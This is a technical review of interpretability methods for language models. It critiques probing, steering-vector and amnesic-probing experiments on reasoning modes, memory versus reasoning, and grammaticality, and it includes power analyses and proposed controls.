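- **Similarity.** Accuracy was higher when two datasets had similar sentence lengths and shared more words, but it stayed well above the level for shuffled labels after a regression removed these effects.
- **Probability.** Ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable. When Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
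- **Plausibility.** Probes trained on plausible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on implausible ones.

Some probes also responded to properties such as truth or plausibility, with a success rate of 11%. To remove this overlap, Li and Kim computed a direction $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ for those properties and subtracted the part of the grammaticality direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that lay along it:

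$$\boldsymbol{\theta}' = \boldsymbol{\theta} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\phi}\rVert^2}\,\boldsymbol{\phi}$$

The results barely changed. Subtracting an average of other grammaticality directions instead left the probes unable to detect errors, which shows that the method can remove a signal when one is present.

Transfer to other languages depended on the model. In the Llama models, probes trained on English worked almost as often on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Chinese as probes trained on those languages, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B the English-trained probes worked far less often.

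The two studies' transfer results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Successful English grammaticality probes averaged 66.6% accuracy in the five strongest models, where chance is 50%, and the proficiency probes also stayed above chance on new collections. Many of the proficiency probes might count as successes by a criterion as lenient as Li and Kim's. The evidence for grammaticality is stronger because the categories were matched within each dataset and the signal remained after checks on surface properties, while the proficiency probes lost most of their lead over three measures of length.

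## Interventions and observed behaviour: does the model use what the probe finds

Even a probe that works in every format shows only that the hidden states contain some information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states while the model is generating an answer and see how the answer changes. Sahoo and colleagues did this for the three reasoning modes, and also compared what the model wrote in each. They conclude from both tests that the model has no separate modes, but the tests were too weak to establish this.

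### Steering and random directions

Steering adds a vector to the hidden states during generation. The usual vector is the difference between two class means. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_s$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ are the average hidden states for reasoning modes $s$ and $t$, the steered hidden state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}_s}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}_s\rVert}$$

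Sahoo and colleagues added the vector at every token position in layer 32. They set the strength $\alpha$ by trying 15 values on five items and keeping the largest that left the output coherent, judging coherence by the average log-probability of the tokens.

A push of the same size in any direction might also have changed the answer, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of equal length before treating the change as evidence about $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. In a steering experiment on an OLMo model, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction lowered the outcome measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. The probe's direction still moved the measure by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

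Random directions are an easy control to beat, however. For small changes, steering along a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ changes a score $s$ by about

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which points in the direction of the fastest increase. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $\mathbf{g}$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014. A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 would have seven times the effect. Beating random directions therefore rules out a general effect of disturbance but leaves many specific explanations.

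Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examined this problem in Qwen3-14B, the model that Sahoo and colleagues used. Random directions covered only a narrow region almost orthogonal to the steering direction. Luo and colleagues also built control directions in the same way as the steering direction but with randomly flipped signs. A quarter of these were too similar to the steering direction, with a cosine above 0.5, so they contained much of what they were meant to control for.

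### A test on 15 questions

Sahoo and colleagues steered the model on up to 15 questions it had previously answered incorrectly. It then answered 40.0% of them correctly with the steering vector, and an average of 31.7% across 20 random directions. If they used all 15 questions, that is six correct answers compared with an average of 4.75, a difference of about one question.

The p-value depends on the number $k$ of the $N$ random directions that do at least as well as the steering vector. The reported value fits five out of 20:

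$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1} = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286$$

The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/21, or about 0.048. The steering vector therefore had to beat all 20 random directions to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and would have missed it with even one tie.

We can estimate the test's power (the probability that it detects a real effect) by assuming that every question has the same chance of recovery and that outcomes are independent. Each random direction has a 31.7% chance of recovering a question.

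| True recovery rate with the steering vector | Probability of p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 81% |

If the true recovery rate under steering were the observed 40%, the test would miss the effect nine times out of ten. Even if steering nearly doubled the recovery rate, to 60%, the test would miss the effect almost half the time. Using more random directions would raise the power in that case from 56% to at most about 61%. Testing more questions would help much more. The model got 105 of the 750 questions wrong, and a test using 100 of those would detect a true recovery rate of 50% more than 90% of the time.

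Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the small scale but still present the experiment as confirmation that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning. The experiment failed to find a link but did not rule one out. The exact 95% interval for six successes in 15 is 16% to 68%, so the data are compatible with anything from a harmful effect to a large benefit.

The choice of layer may also have hidden an effect. The probe was most accurate at layer 32, but that layer is 80% of the way through the model. Sahoo and colleagues found that steering changed the apparent reasoning mode more in earlier layers, although random directions did so too. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the most effective layer for seven behaviours in four models, and all the chosen layers were between about 35% and 70% of the way through.

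In another experiment, Sahoo and colleagues added two steering vectors at once, each towards a different mode. The output became incoherent every time, as it did with pairs of random vectors. They take this as evidence that only the size of the intervention matters, but if every intervention makes the output incoherent, the experiment can't show whether direction matters too.

### What a recovered answer measures

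A wrong answer can become right without any change in reasoning mode. The 105 wrong answers consist of 67 from LogiQA, 16 from ARC and 22 from αNLI, based on the model's accuracy on each benchmark. Guessing would get a quarter of the four-option questions and half of the two-option ones right, or about 30% overall. If the steered questions were a similar mix, steering in random directions did about as well as guessing. It may only have made the model change its first answer.

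Conversely, a successful change of mode might not improve accuracy. If the vector switched the model from deduction to induction on a LogiQA question that requires deduction, a correct answer could become less likely. Sahoo and colleagues steered away from one mode and towards whichever other mode was most common among the model's correct answers. But a mode can be common among correct answers because its benchmark is easy, which doesn't make it a better way to solve questions from another benchmark.

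The share of responses that changed mode would be a more direct measure. Sahoo and colleagues say this share was comparable for the steering vector and the random directions, but give no figures.

A significant result would also have been ambiguous, because the vector from the deductive average to the inductive average is also the vector from LogiQA to ARC. If adding it had changed the model's reasoning, the cause could have been a representation of induction or a representation of short science questions without a passage.

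### Comparing the written reasoning

For their behavioural test, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each reasoning mode. The deductive description mentions known rules, premises and syllogisms, the inductive one mentions patterns and generalisation from examples, and the abductive one mentions competing explanations and the elimination of weaker hypotheses. They used hidden states from the model's last layer to represent both the descriptions and the model's written reasoning, then assigned each response to the description with the highest cosine similarity.

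The assigned mode matched the intended one in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. Sahoo and colleagues call this only marginally above chance and infer that the model uses a largely uniform strategy. The difference is small, but it is very unlikely to be random. With 750 responses, the standard error at chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}}{750}} \approx 1.7\%$$

so the result is about 5.3 standard errors above chance. In absolute numbers, about 319 responses matched, when chance would give 250.

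How far the model adapts its reasoning can't be read from this figure without knowing how well the method recognises a mode. If it recognises a share $a$ of the intended modes and guesses the rest, agreement is

$$a + \frac{1-a}{3} = 0.425 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.14$$

The method may work perfectly, in which case the model follows the intended mode in only 14% of responses beyond chance matches. Or the model may always follow the intended mode, and the method detects it only 14% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues accept that the method may miss subtle differences and suggest counting explicit steps, such as syllogisms or eliminated hypotheses.

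The method needs a test on responses whose mode of reasoning is known. Researchers could ask a model to solve the same problem once by applying rules and once by eliminating explanations, then check whether the descriptions distinguish the two. If they don't, low agreement on the benchmarks is weak evidence about the model's strategy.

The agreement beyond chance could also come from subject matter. A response to an αNLI question is likely to discuss explanations because the question asks for one, and a response to LogiQA may mention premises because the passage contains an argument. Either could resemble the intended description whatever reasoning the model used. Researchers could check this by matching the questions alone to the descriptions. If that gave 42.5% agreement, the written reasoning would add no evidence that the model adapts to the task.

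### Steering between memory and reasoning

Hong and colleagues report much clearer effects from steering along their direction that separates reasoning from memory. They added the direction for questions labelled as reasoning and subtracted it for those labelled as memory. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the four base models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
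|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | +7.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +9.3 | +4.1 | +6.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | +12.6 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +15.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | +5.8 | +0.8 | +5.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | +5.6 | +0.9 | +2.9 | +5.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two. Hong and colleagues tuned the intervention's strength in steps of 0.05 on validation questions and used the best value on separate test questions, so they could not pick a strength that happened to score best on the test.

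However, the March 2025 version of their paper reports no control with random directions. Such a control would need the same tuning, because a random direction might also raise accuracy at some strength. Several of the gains are only about one point, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

The lack of a control matters most for a follow-up on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered incorrectly and for which its position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's label. Steering towards the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen, because every answer started out wrong. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, random directions corrected 31.7% of wrong answers, though on questions with fewer options. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell how much of the 21% depends on the direction used.

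The results at different strengths are better evidence. As Hong and colleagues increased $\alpha$ from zero, all four models improved on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, its altered version. Accuracy on the memory questions from MMLU-Pro rose as $\alpha$ decreased. General disruption is unlikely to help different questions depending on the sign of $\alpha$, so the direction probably contains something relevant to the answers.

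Negative values of $\alpha$ reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where −0.05 slightly improved it. This fits Hong and colleagues' suspicion that the models answered some GSM8K problems from memory, but the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic may also be harder and therefore more sensitive to any loss of ability.

### Effects on accuracy without a change in reasoning

A direction can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the category it was meant to capture. Suppose a steering vector is the sum of a category part $\mathbf{c}$ and a format or answer-style part $\mathbf{f}$. For small changes, its effect on the score is

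$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{f})$$

The experiment measures only the total effect. If the gain comes entirely from $\mathbf{f}$, the vector will still outperform random directions, and reversing the vector will still reverse the effect.

Answer style could plausibly explain some of Hong and colleagues' gains. Many of their reasoning questions are mathematical, so adding the direction may make the model more likely to write out calculations. That would help with GSM8K even if the model was no better at choosing which calculation to do. Subtracting the direction might lead to short, direct answers, which suit factual questions. Response length could matter too, because Hong and colleagues allowed only 200 tokens, and a model that ran out before giving its answer would be marked wrong.

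Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, showed that a steering direction can follow an answer's letter more than its meaning. They used NormBank, which labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They computed the direction with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept it fixed and reassigned the letters.

With the original letters, steering raised the preference for the intended answer by 4.63 more than random directions did, on a log-likelihood scale. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still raised the preference for the old letters by 3.00, but the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. Someone who tested only the original letters would have seen a large, direction-specific gain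 and might have concluded that the vector controlled judgments about social norms.

Gao and colleagues isolated the component of the vector that most directly changed the model's preference between the option letters. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The pattern varied between datasets, and on one about moral judgments the vector's effect depended more on meaning than on letters. Researchers therefore have to check whether a steering vector tracks answer letters.

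Hong and colleagues computed their direction from the questions, without contrasting answer letters, so it may not have this flaw. Reordering the options in MMLU-Pro would test for it. Researchers could test for answer style by checking whether steering changes response length or the number of written calculations, and by steering along a direction computed from those properties alone. If that direction produced the same gains, the accuracy results would no longer favour a reasoning direction.

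Open-ended answers can also contradict multiple-choice results. Raj steered models towards and away from hallucination, using directions and strengths chosen on two-option questions. The directions easily outperformed random ones on those questions, but in open-ended responses, steering either way raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Raj notes that a specific effect does not make a direction the model's unique representation of a behaviour.

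### Removing a property

Steering shows how a model responds when researchers add something to its hidden states, sometimes in amounts that ordinary prompts never produce. Removing information from those states tests whether the model depends on it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still predicted words.

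They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the new probe's accuracy was no more than one point above that of always choosing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before they deleted any directions, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of words when the words were visible in its input.

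| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
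| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the more common label. Removing that information did not reduce the model's word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property reduced word accuracy. This is direct evidence that a model can contain linearly decodable information that it doesn't need for its task at that layer.

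The opposite result is harder to interpret, because removal may delete other information. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran a second control, giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for broad part of speech. It recovered only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the procedure had removed more than the intended property.

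More precise methods reduce this side effect. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They then tried LEACE and a simpler method that uses category averages to delete one direction per category. With these methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal in every case, but far less than it had with the original method. Removing broad part of speech with LEACE reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 90.2%, whereas accuracy fell to 61.9% in the original study.

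If removing what the probe finds lowered accuracy on the three pooled benchmarks, the result would be as ambiguous as it is for steering. Like the regression on source, removal would take out format and reasoning mode together, and restoring the mode labels would also restore the information about which benchmark each question came from. Elazar and colleagues similarly warn that the features they remove may only correlate with the property.

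Researchers could use LEACE to remove the two dimensions that separate the three averages at layer 32, at every token position, and compare this with removing two random dimensions. The result would be more informative if accuracy did not fall. If Qwen3-14B still answered 86% of the questions correctly, its accuracy would not depend on the separation the probe found, whether that separation came from format or from reasoning mode. Sahoo and colleagues did not run this test. Hong and colleagues define a similar removal for their single direction, but their reported experiments add or subtract the direction instead.

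Even if accuracy did not change, the model might still have reasoning modes. It may represent them non-linearly or have used them before layer 32. Later layers can also rebuild what researchers remove. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Researchers should therefore repeat the removal at several layers and check with new probes that the information does not return.
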